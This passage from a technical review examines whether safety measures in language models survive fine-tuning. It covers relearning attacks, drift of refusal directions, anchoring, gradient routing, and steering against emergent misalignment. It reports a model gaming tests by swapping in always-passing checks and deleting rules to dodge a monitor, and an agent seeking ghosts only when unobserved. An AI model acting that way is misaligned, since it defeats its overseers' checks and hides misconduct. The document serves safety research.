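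A large condition number κ may not slow the part of the attack that matters. Suppose the loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and the attacker starts at x = y = 1. One step with a learning rate of 0.001 brings x to zero and cuts the loss by 99.9%, from 500.5 to about 0.5. Only the remaining progress along y is very slow. To protect a model, the developer has to ensure that the change the attacker needs lies along the flat directions. Even then, κ describes the curvature around one point, and in a deep network the curvature changes as the attacker updates the weights. None of the four relearning studies measured κ, so they can't show whether it predicts resistance in language models.

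### Preparing a model for later unlearning

*Ready2Unlearn* (2025) changes training to make later requests to remove data easier for a model's developer to carry out, rather than to defend the model against attackers. This could help when a developer learns only after pretraining that a subject is dangerous or that a document should not have been in the data, which is too late for filtering or SGTM.

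Making a capability easier to remove may also make it easier to relearn. If a small change δ to the parameters is enough to remove a capability, the opposite change, −δ, restores it. An attacker who doesn't have the old weights still has to find that change, but it is a small one. Tests of a model prepared for easy removal should therefore measure both how much unlearning damages other abilities and how much effort it takes to reverse the unlearning.

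### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

Fine-tuning on unrelated text helps show whether a defence has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, in place of the papers on biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change, so WikiText had not taught them the subject. Models with circuit breaking but no filtering quickly regained their knowledge, so circuit breaking must have only suppressed it.

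Refusing to answer is different from lacking the knowledge to answer. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock usually has the information, so an attacker only has to change whether it answers. This is why a few fine-tuning steps undid most of Llama-2's refusals in Qi and colleagues' test, while restoring biology knowledge to a small model trained on Wikipedia took tens of millions of tokens. The contrast doesn't mean that one defence is better designed than the other, because teaching a model a field of science takes more than the few examples needed to make it comply.

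O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering protects against knowledge, meaning precise facts from a small part of the training text, but not against propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply. To check this, they attacked several models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered for general harmfulness. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing a few examples of harmful answers.

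The explanation is still a hypothesis, since the two sets of models differ in size, data and training as well as in what the filter removed. A better test would be to pretrain one model with both kinds of filter and attack each separately. The test would also have to measure willingness and competence separately. A model that has lost its refusals but never learned virology may agree to give a dangerous protocol and then write a useless one. Whether that attack counts as a success would depend on whether the test counts agreement or correct answers.

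The encouraging results for SGTM, GRAM and token filtering have limited relevance to alignment. Developers want a model's disposition not to deceive to withstand fine-tuning, but the tests of these methods didn't measure any disposition. They showed that a model is slow to relearn a subject it barely encountered in training, which is not evidence that an attacker would be slow to change how a model uses what it learned well.

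## Whether imposed geometry survives further training

A developer who anchors a concept to a direction during pretraining will want to use that direction after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and perhaps reinforcement learning have changed the weights. This ordinary training can move the concept even if no attacker is trying to. Projecting out the old direction then removes only part of the concept and may damage whatever the model now represents along that direction.

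### Why a direction can drift

Suppose one layer produces an activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. For any rotation R,

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

If training rotates every activation and applies the opposite rotation to the weights that read it, the model's predictions stay exactly the same. The prediction loss is therefore the same for all these arrangements, and the regularizer selects one of them. Switching the regularizer off doesn't by itself move the concept's direction, because the loss has zero gradient along the set of equally good arrangements. But later training changes the weights for other reasons and can rotate the direction as a side effect, and without the regularizer nothing corrects this.

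If a concept's direction turns by 20 degrees, the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.94, and the anchor penalty, 1 − cos 20°, is only 0.06. Yet projecting out the old direction leaves sin 20°, or 34%, of the concept's amplitude. This remainder is mostly perpendicular to the new direction, so a layer that reads exactly along the new direction receives 0.34², or 12%, of the original signal. A layer that learns to read the remainder can recover the full signal by multiplying it by about three.

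Adding a concept is much less sensitive to drift than removing it. After the same 20-degree turn, 94% of a push along the old direction still acts along the new one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant, although their cosine with the final pretrained direction is only about 0.3. At that cosine, 30% of a push acts along the final direction, but projecting out the early direction would remove only 9% of the concept's strength along it. Successful steering with an old direction is therefore poor evidence that projecting it out would still remove the concept.

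### Reasons to expect persistence

The best reason to expect imposed geometry to survive further training is that other weights depend on where the concept is. Rotating the concept causes no error only if everything that reads it rotates too. If a later layer still reads along the old direction and is tuned to a signal of 1, a 20-degree rotation reduces the signal to 0.94, a squared error of about 0.004. The rotation also adds a component of 0.34 perpendicular to the old direction. If the model reads something else along that perpendicular direction, the squared error there is 0.12, about 30 times as large.

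In this simple linear picture, interference with neighbouring concepts does more to keep a concept's direction in place than the components that read the concept do. An anchored concept may have few such neighbours if the developer has cleared the dimension it occupies. If the model satisfies the anchor with a copy of the concept that it doesn't use, the prediction loss does nothing to keep that copy in place.

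Advocates of early shaping, including Fraser and Wielopolski, also appeal to critical learning periods. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and later switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted past an initial period, the networks never reached normal accuracy, even with extensive further training. This shows that a network may fail to learn later what it missed at the start, but not that a structure added early will last. The effect also depended on the type of deficit, since networks that began with upside-down pictures recovered almost completely.

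Another argument is that fine-tuning changes little. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which add a matrix BA of rank r to each chosen weight matrix. With r = 16 and 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen adapter could affect only 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the squared length of a typical direction. Training doesn't choose at random, though. Deleting a direction r̂ from everything a layer writes takes only the change

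W ← W − r̂r̂ᵀW

which has rank one. A rank-16 update has more than enough room to turn or erase a concept if the training data favour it.

Architectural separation, as in GRAM's removable modules, is more durable in one respect, because a switch that turns off a set of weights still turns off the same weights after further training. But training can change how knowledge is divided between the modules and the shared parameters, a question that Roland and colleagues leave open. Post-training that includes virology and updates the shared parameters can store virology knowledge in them. Changes to the shared layers might also alter the activations that a module receives, making it less effective when switched on.

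### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give the clearest account of how later training can damage a good representation. They analysed a two-layer linear network, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which B produces the pretrained representation and v is a new output layer. For a training example (x, y), gradient descent changes B in proportion to

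(y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

The representation of another input x′ therefore moves by an amount proportional to x · x′. Representations of inputs similar to the training examples move, while those of inputs at right angles to them stay where they were. Meanwhile, the output layer v adapts to the representations that moved. The network then fails on unfamiliar inputs because their representations haven't changed and no longer fit v.

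The error in brackets is largest at the start, when v is random, so much of the distortion happens early. On ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data, fine-tuning the whole network was 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data than training only the output layer, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Training the output layer first and then the whole network avoided most of the damage.

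A language model keeps its old output layer during fine-tuning, so the initial mismatch is usually smaller, but the same mechanism could still affect safety. Fine-tuning on maths problems changes how a model represents them, and the later layers adjust to that change. The data contains no harmful requests, so training would not correct the later layers if they stopped turning representations of those requests into refusals.

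### Measurements of refusal and persona directions

In studies of finished models, refusal directions drift even under small updates and harmless data. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models with low-rank adapters on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue for ten epochs. They extracted the refusal direction again at several checkpoints and compared it with the original. The direction shifted most in the first epoch, and it drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models.

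Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the same thing over three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They used rank-16 adapters on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models. In some runs they also mixed in 500 safety examples, training the model either on the examples' answers or to match the original model's outputs on them. The table gives averages over three task orders. The third column is calculated from the cosines, as in the 20-degree example.

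| Model and later training | Cosine with original refusal direction | Amplitude left after projecting out the original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 1.000 | 0% | 52.1% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 68% | 69.6% |
| Mistral, with safety answers | 0.718 | 70% | 1.0% |
| Mistral, matching original outputs | 0.976 | 22% | 46.7% |
| Llama, before | 1.000 | 0% | 5.8% |
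| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 45% | 38.3% |
| Llama, with safety answers | 0.827 | 56% | 1.2% |
| Llama, matching original outputs | 0.995 | 10% | 4.9% |

A cosine of 0.737 is a turn of about 43 degrees, enough that deleting the original direction has almost no effect. The refusal direction had turned slightly further in the safest Mistral model than in the least safe one, so its drift does not measure lost safety. The safety answers also raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless but alarming requests from 13.0% to 66.4%, compared with 18.1% when it matched the original outputs.

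How much of a model's geometry can survive also depends on the kind of training. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and coding, comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. For seven concepts, they divided the distance between the average activations for contrasting examples after training by the distance before. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. Behaviour on alignment tests also shifted more after supervised fine-tuning, by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 after reinforcement learning.

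This is encouraging for developers who rely on reinforcement learning, but the measure records only the length of the difference between two averages. That difference can turn by 20 degrees without changing length, so the result doesn't show that an old direction would still work. Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning moves some concepts. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked concept axes in Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, during 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Among the five layers it examined, layer 27 accounted for most of the movement in the 20 most displaced concepts.

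Persona directions seem to last better, with exceptions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that in OLMo-3, preference training did most to weaken the effect of steering toward "evil" and "sycophantic", and the final reinforcement learning stage weakened it little further. In their repeat of the work on Apertus-8B, however, "evil" directions from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining hardly steered the finished assistant. Fine-tuning can also move traits very quickly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that when all the parameters of four models were updated, the size of the drift levelled off by step 10.

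### When the information stays but the model stops using it

A safeguard can fail in ways other than its direction rotating. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes a change in the refusal region from harmful requests moving out of that region. A model can also keep representing a request as harmful while its later layers stop using that representation to produce a refusal.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Attacks then succeeded 97% to 98% of the time on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Linear probes on the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97. The team trained a new probe for each model, so the result shows that the information remained readable in those layers, but not that it kept its original direction.

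*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports something similar after benign fine-tuning. A signal for refusal still grows through the middle and late layers, but a signal for compliance appears earlier and ends up stronger. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the original model's restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. The readings from earlier layers are better evidence that the refusal signal survived, because the final activation largely determines the output whatever went wrong before it.

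An anchored concept could fail in the same way if fine-tuning taught the later layers to read it from somewhere else.

### Topology during alignment fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (June 2026), Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues studied the overall arrangement of activations. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint they ran the same 750 prompts and treated the final-token activation for each prompt as a point in space.

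Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud. It joins all points closer than some distance ε, then increases ε and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Features that last over a wide range of ε reflect the cloud's larger structure. Comparing the records from successive checkpoints shows how fast the shape is changing.

In all four models, the rate of change rose, peaked early and then fell. In Gemma-3-1B, it peaked near step 20. To test whether the change was really concentrated early, the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, more of the change occurred in the first third of the true order than was typical of the shuffled orders. The three models that had not been instruction-tuned refused only 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, so their internal arrangement changed with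 almost no visible effect on refusal.

This supports the other evidence that the first steps of fine-tuning matter most, but it can't show whether an anchored direction would survive. Persistent homology uses only the distances between points, so the result would be the same even if the whole cloud of concepts rotated by 90 degrees. The cloud's shape could also change a lot while one concept stayed in place.

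### Structure that a robot model lost

The most discouraging measurement comes from robotics. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, July 2026) studied π₀, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It starts from a pretrained vision-language model, and developers fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations.

The team tested whether the activations behind the robot's actions still matched the meaning of the instruction. They trained small networks to map both into a shared space, then checked how often the right instruction was the closest match on tasks not used to train the mapping. Accuracy was 62.74% before fine-tuning, dropped sharply within the first few thousand steps, partly recovered, then fell again late in training. The researchers retrained the mapping at every checkpoint, so a simple rotation of the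 activations can't explain the drop, and some of the structure had become harder to recover even with a new mapping.

Success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout, so ordinary testing would have missed the loss. Success on altered tasks rose and then fell, much as the match with instructions did. Ranking the six fine-tuned checkpoints by either of these last two measures gives almost the same order (rank correlation 0.943), but six checkpoints from one run are a small sample.

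Robot demonstrations are far narrower than the data used to train a chat assistant, and learning to output movements is a bigger change than learning to answer politely. So the study is best read as a warning about narrow fine-tuning, where a model can do well on the new task without the structure from its earlier training.

### Natural and imposed geometry

All the directions and structures in these measurements arose from ordinary training, without a developer choosing their positions. They also differ in how much later training supports them. Du and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained models and found that the truthfulness direction carried over but the refusal direction did not. Post-training still involves predicting text, which needs some representation of what is true. Training on a maths dataset without harmful requests does nothing to maintain the refusal direction.

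An imposed direction could survive further training or drift, depending on whether the model uses the anchored axis to predict text. The survival or drift of a natural direction is therefore weak evidence about an imposed one.

The closest evidence on imposed structure comes from experiments that shaped representations with training data and contrastive losses. Models trained on tagged harmful text still separated safe from harmful passages better after instruction tuning, and DCR's contrastive stage still benefited behaviour after later safety training. Neither experiment measured whether a particular direction rotated during the later training.

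The published anchoring experiments report no later training phase. In the network with a reserved dimension for red, the repulsion was almost gone by the middle of training, yet red could still be removed cleanly at the end. So the cleared space didn't fill up as soon as the repulsion weakened. But the task and the colours stayed the same throughout, and the anchor had replaced the repulsion. Training a language model on web text, then on dialogue, and then with reinforcement learning would be a much harder test of whether the geometry survives.

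### Keeping the constraint on

The most direct remedy is to continue the regularizer through post-training. Du, Fan and colleagues tried a version of this for the natural refusal direction. Their method, ProCon, records how far each training token's activation x extends along the original refusal direction r, and penalises any change:

L = L_task + α |r · x_now − r · x_original|

summed over layers and tokens. They compared a mild penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) with a strong one (1 or 2) that they switched off after the early epochs.

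| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on reasoning and dialogue | Attack success | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Safety-critical layers frozen | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| 1,000 safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| Safety examples and strong early penalty | 12.9% | 67.0% |

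The penalty also kept the direction closer to where it had started. The early version did best, which is encouraging because it suggests that a direction that survives the first phase of fine-tuning may need less protection afterwards. However, the versions differ in the strength of the penalty as well as its timing, and the early version needs longer training. The penalty alone was much less effective on Llama-3-8B, where attack success was 62.7% with the mild version and 37.9% with the early one, compared with 71.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

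ProCon constrains activations only on the text in the training set. If that text is all harmless, the average activation for harmful requests can still move, and the refusal direction will move with it. This may be why adding safety examples helped so much. An anchor would have the same problem, because its attractive term works only on labelled examples of the concept. To hold "deceit" in place during post-training, a developer would have to keep supplying labelled examples of deceit.

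Penalties on outputs are easier to apply. During supervised fine-tuning, Elcock and colleagues penalized departures from the original model's predictions. At the highest penalty weight they tried, the average behavioural shift in two models fell from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, and the distances between contrasting concepts also moved back toward their original values. Such a penalty preserves the original model's behaviour, good or bad. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, matching the original outputs kept Mistral's refusal direction nearly fixed, and the model still complied with almost half of harmful requests.

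Xu and colleagues used an anchor to repair their robot model. During fine-tuning, they pulled part of each activation toward a frozen encoder's representation of the instruction and left another part free for physical detail. Average success in one simulator rose from 36.1% to 43.8%. This shows that constraining representations can help a model learn a new task, but the target here was useful for that task, whereas an axis for deceit wouldn't help a model solve maths problems.

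### Freezing parameters and finding the direction again

If every parameter up to the anchored layer is frozen, the same text always produces the same activation there, because that activation depends only on the input and those parameters. Freezing only a few middle layers does not guarantee this, because earlier layers can still change their input. Du, Fan and colleagues' comparison included a method that freezes the layers most important to safety. It lowered reasoning accuracy by more than 6 points, and when the training data included 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence (76.2% against 67.1%).

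Even if a developer freezes every layer up to the anchor, training can still change the later layers so that they don't use the concept, and the frozen layers can't learn anything new. A developer might accept that for a short round of alignment training, but it would heavily restrict long reinforcement learning runs meant to teach new skills.

The remedy that takes the least work is to let the direction drift and estimate it again afterwards from fresh examples. The layer may need updating too. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on medical text and added the original refusal direction at the layer where refusal was now easiest to find. The success rate of an optimised text attack fell from 31% to 4%. This result comes from only one model, and adding a direction is less sensitive to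 drift than removing one.

Finding the direction again doesn't guarantee control either. In the original Llama-3-8B, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado eliminated 69% of refusals by projecting out the refusal direction. After training on the three tasks with safety answers mixed in, projecting out the newly estimated direction eliminated only 6%. Refusal had come to depend on something that a single direction at that layer didn't capture. Re-estimating the direction also loses one of the main advantages of anchoring, which is knowing in advance where to intervene. The concept's separation from other concepts might remain an advantage, if it survives the drift.

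### An experiment that would settle the question

A proper test would pretrain one language model design, with perhaps a billion parameters, in four versions on the same text:

- without an anchor
- with an anchor during pretraining only
- with an anchor during pretraining and all later training
- with an anchor added only at the end of post-training, using the same number of labels

All four versions would then go through identical supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, followed by benign fine-tuning on an unrelated task. A concept such as formality would be a sensible start because its labels are fairly reliable. Each version would need several random seeds, and the researchers should save checkpoints every few steps early in each phase, when most of the change seems to happen.

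At every checkpoint, they would re-estimate the concept's direction and measure its angle to the original direction and its overlap with other concepts. They would project out the old and new directions separately, record the effect on the concept and on unrelated text, and train a new probe to look for any remaining trace of the concept. For the unanchored model, the original direction would be the one found at the end of pretraining.

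The angles need a baseline, because two estimates of an unchanged direction also differ. If D is the distance between the two class averages, V is the total variance within each class and n is the number of examples per class, two independent estimates have a cosine of roughly

1 / (1 + 2V/(nD²))

With 112 examples per class and V equal to ten times D², the cosine is 0.85, which could be mistaken for a 32-degree drift. Using the same examples at every checkpoint reduces this error, and a second, independent set would show how much remains.

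The imposed geometry has survived if projecting out the original axis still removes the concept after all the later training, with no more side effects than before. If the axis has turned but the new direction is still better separated from other concepts than in the unanchored model, the developer no longer knows the direction in advance but can still target the concept more precisely. If the model anchored only at the end does just as well, there is little reason to impose the geometry before alignment training.

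## How shaping affects generalization

"Generalization" can refer to two claims about shaped models. The first is that a structure taught from a few labels extends to unlabelled cases of the same concept. Experiments on small models support this fairly well. Models represented orange near red although orange was rarely labelled, and reserved parameters absorbed much of what models learned from unlabelled Spanish. The second is that alignment training carries over better to new situations when the structure is already in place. This matters more in practice because a developer can demonstrate honesty in a few thousand conversations, but the assistant will have millions more.

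### Disentangled representations

Older research tested a similar idea on images. A disentangled representation stores each independent factor of an image, such as an object's shape, size or colour, in its own dimension. A network that has learned "blue" and "square" separately might then handle blue squares correctly without having trained on any.

Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes further assumptions about the data or the model. A simple case shows why. Suppose size s and hue c are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Then

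u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2

are also independent and normally distributed. A network that stores u and v can account for the images exactly as well as one that stores s and c, although each of its dimensions mixes size with hue. Anchoring gets around this problem because it uses labels.

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero et al., 2021) reports a second result, which is more troubling for early shaping. Montero and colleagues withheld some combinations of factors while training autoencoders, then tested whether the networks could reconstruct them. The networks generalized only weakly, no matter how disentangled their representations were. A decoder that received the true factors as input had the same trouble. Its input was a perfect representation, so the weakness lay in the layers that read it. By analogy, even if a language model has a clean direction for deceit,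 its later layers may not respond to it properly in a situation that alignment training left out.

### An agent with partial oversight

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing in a setting where the developer can check only some of an agent's behaviour. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost in random places. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, or after 32 steps.

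Each of the two squares is independently under oversight with probability p. If the agent finishes on a square without oversight, the training procedure has no information about which of the two it reached. The agent, however, observes which squares are under oversight. No reward function can specify the desired behaviour here, because the reward can't depend on something the developer doesn't observe.

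The agent's network has two experts, one for each destination, and a gate that mixes their outputs. When an episode ends under oversight, only the expert for the square the agent reached learns from it, and the gate learns to favour that expert. Other episodes update the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers use only the diamond expert.

They compared this with two baselines. Naive training gives a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other final square. Data filtering discards every episode that ended without oversight.

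The naive agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise, because with a discount of 0.97 per step, an unobserved ghost two steps away is worth about 10% more than a diamond five steps away (1/0.97³ ≈ 1.10). The agent trained with data filtering failed to learn the task at 10% oversight, even with long training. The routed agent did better than both baselines with as little as 1% oversight, and at 5% it performed about as well as they did at 30%. The baselines' scores rose at higher oversight levels largely because more of the test grids were also under oversight.

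This is a clear case of a few labels controlling behaviour in situations where the developer has no labels. But the policy had only about 273,000 parameters, and the labels shaped the network during the same training that taught the task, so the experiment doesn't test structure imposed before that training. Cloud and colleagues also note that the method requires the remaining expert to act coherently without the other, which won't be true in general.

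### Reward hacking in larger models

The later *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The researchers add two sets of neurons to a pretrained model, one of them called the "forget" neurons. When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, training on that answer updates only the forget neurons. Other answers update both sets. The developer deletes the forget neurons at the end.

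In the main test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a program and a test to check it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model gave up that trick and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of its answers before the researchers deleted one of the two sets, and it hardly cheated at all afterwards. Its success rate on a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When both sets learned from every answer, the model still cheated in about 22% of its answers after the researchers deleted one set.

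The likely explanation for this result is that the routed model already earned its reward through the detectable trick, so training gave it little incentive to discover the others. That makes the result less encouraging, because deleting the forget neurons didn't have to remove any behaviour that the monitor had missed. Toy tests on a 135-million-parameter model are more informative, because that model did learn undetected forms of cheating, and deletion suppressed those as well. The researchers found only weak evidence that absorption was responsible, and they warn that the method fails when what the forget neurons learn from detected hacks doesn't extend to undetected ones.

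All these neurons were new at the start of post-training, so a developer can apparently get this kind of control without having structured the pretrained model.

### Emergent misalignment

Training sometimes generalizes too broadly. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts rose from 0% to 40%. Tice and colleagues also saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning on bad advice.

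A model trained on bad financial advice can learn to give bad advice about money, or it can become an assistant that harms its users more broadly. The training data fit both outcomes equally well. If a direction in activation space encodes the broad trait, a developer who knows that direction can try to keep the model from learning the trait while still letting it learn the narrow behavior.

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) change how a model generalizes by removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. They find directions for these concepts in the model, have people interpret them, and project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. They remove the projection afterwards. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two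 models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, in which the developer adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A persona vector is a difference-of-averages direction for a trait such as sycophancy. While the vector is added, the model does not have to shift along that direction to fit the data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

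A small calculation shows how both methods can work. Let a be the strength of the trait that the model's own weights produce, starting at 0. Let t be the strength that best fits the training data, and c the amount the developer adds. Near the best fit, the loss is roughly

½(a + c − t)²

so training stops at a = t − c. Without steering, the model acquires the whole trait (a = t). With c = t, the added vector already accounts for the trait, and a stays at 0. Ablation also leaves a at 0, but for a different reason: the later layers receive nothing along the direction whatever a is, so a has no effect on the loss and no gradient.

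Steering therefore depends on choosing the right strength, and too much should push the trait below its starting level. Chen and Arditi (2025) observed something like this in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* when they fine-tuned on ordinary medical text, which doesn't encourage sycophancy or hallucination. Preventative steering pushed the scores for both traits from their normal levels to about zero. Ablation has no strength to set, but the later layers adapt to the missing direction during training, and the direction is restored afterward.

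### What a known direction fails to control

Chen and Arditi also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but learning to assert unfamiliar facts also made the model more likely to invent them. Steering the finished model to suppress the extra hallucination reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while preventative steering, which is applied during training, left it at 79%.

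They measured general knowledge but not safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested three models on hallucination data, which by itself seems to have made them much more willing to answer harmful requests. The unsteered models expressed the trait at rates of 89% or more. The table shows what the strongest steering did:

| Model | Hallucination after steering | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering |
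|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. That side effect was beneficial, but others were mixed. Steering against sycophancy raised attack success on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly on another. General knowledge and coherence barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the side effects.

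Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may be why the trait itself was so much harder to change in the later study. Each result in that study comes from a single run. Still, this is the kind of entanglement that early shaping is supposed to reduce.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for a more selective target. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in the middle of the network that could cause misalignment in the original model and reverse it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalized a feature only when it moved beyond its original value in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

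λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,original)²

where zₖ is the activation of feature k. Features found with the financial data also worked for bad advice in other fields and for insecure code. Averaged over six fields, one setting reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers and a 4% relative loss in learning the intended task. This was a better tradeoff than preventative steering gave.

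When the researchers trained for more epochs, misalignment came back even under strong penalties. It also came back when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so changes to those layers weren't needed to get around the block. The model had found another way to represent much the same thing at the blocked layer. Restoring the original model's activations there removed the misalignment again, and a new search found other features in that layer that could also control it.

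That is a serious problem for any method that relies on knowing a direction. Anchoring would help if it made the model keep the trait in one place with no usable alternative, but the anchor penalty doesn't prevent a second copy. The researchers in these studies also found their directions after pretraining, sometimes by first training a misaligned model for comparison. Their results show what a developer could do with known geometry, but provide no evidence that imposing the geometry makes these methods work better.

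Simpler defences also perform well. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five approaches, including steering with an "evil" vector. The best overall was mixing ordinary instruction data into the fine-tuning data, with examples chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't include this method in their comparison. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping the fine-tuning early, which requires no access to activations.

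Another popular defence is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model attributes it to the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common defences, including this one, can hide misconduct until a prompt resembles the training context. It didn't test preventative steering, so a steered model may have the same problem.

### Shaped and unshaped models after the same training

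The fairest way to test how shaping affects generalization is to give a shaped model and an unshaped one the same later training, then compare them on cases it didn't cover. In most experiments of this kind, researchers have shaped the model by changing its training text and have measured only its behaviour.

The most favourable result is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where the models with early comments did better on unfamiliar dilemmas. These models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the other models put learning and creativity first.

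In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters to assign crews to trading runs for an invented shipping business. The models could pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores price. One version of GLM-4.5-Air first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two principles lead to the same choice.

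When the principles later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. The earlier text had determined what the models learned from ambiguous examples, which is what advocates of early shaping want. But the effect was fragile. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite principle, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite the charter and still endorsed it in conversation.

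The researchers also tested the two of the charter's seven clauses that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. On these, GLM-4.5-Air was right 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Part of this improvement came from worked examples of the two clauses in the charter documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions. The model was therefore partly reproducing demonstrations from an earlier phase, which is less impressive than applying a principle to a new case.

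The effect of shaping also depends on the later training method. In another Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

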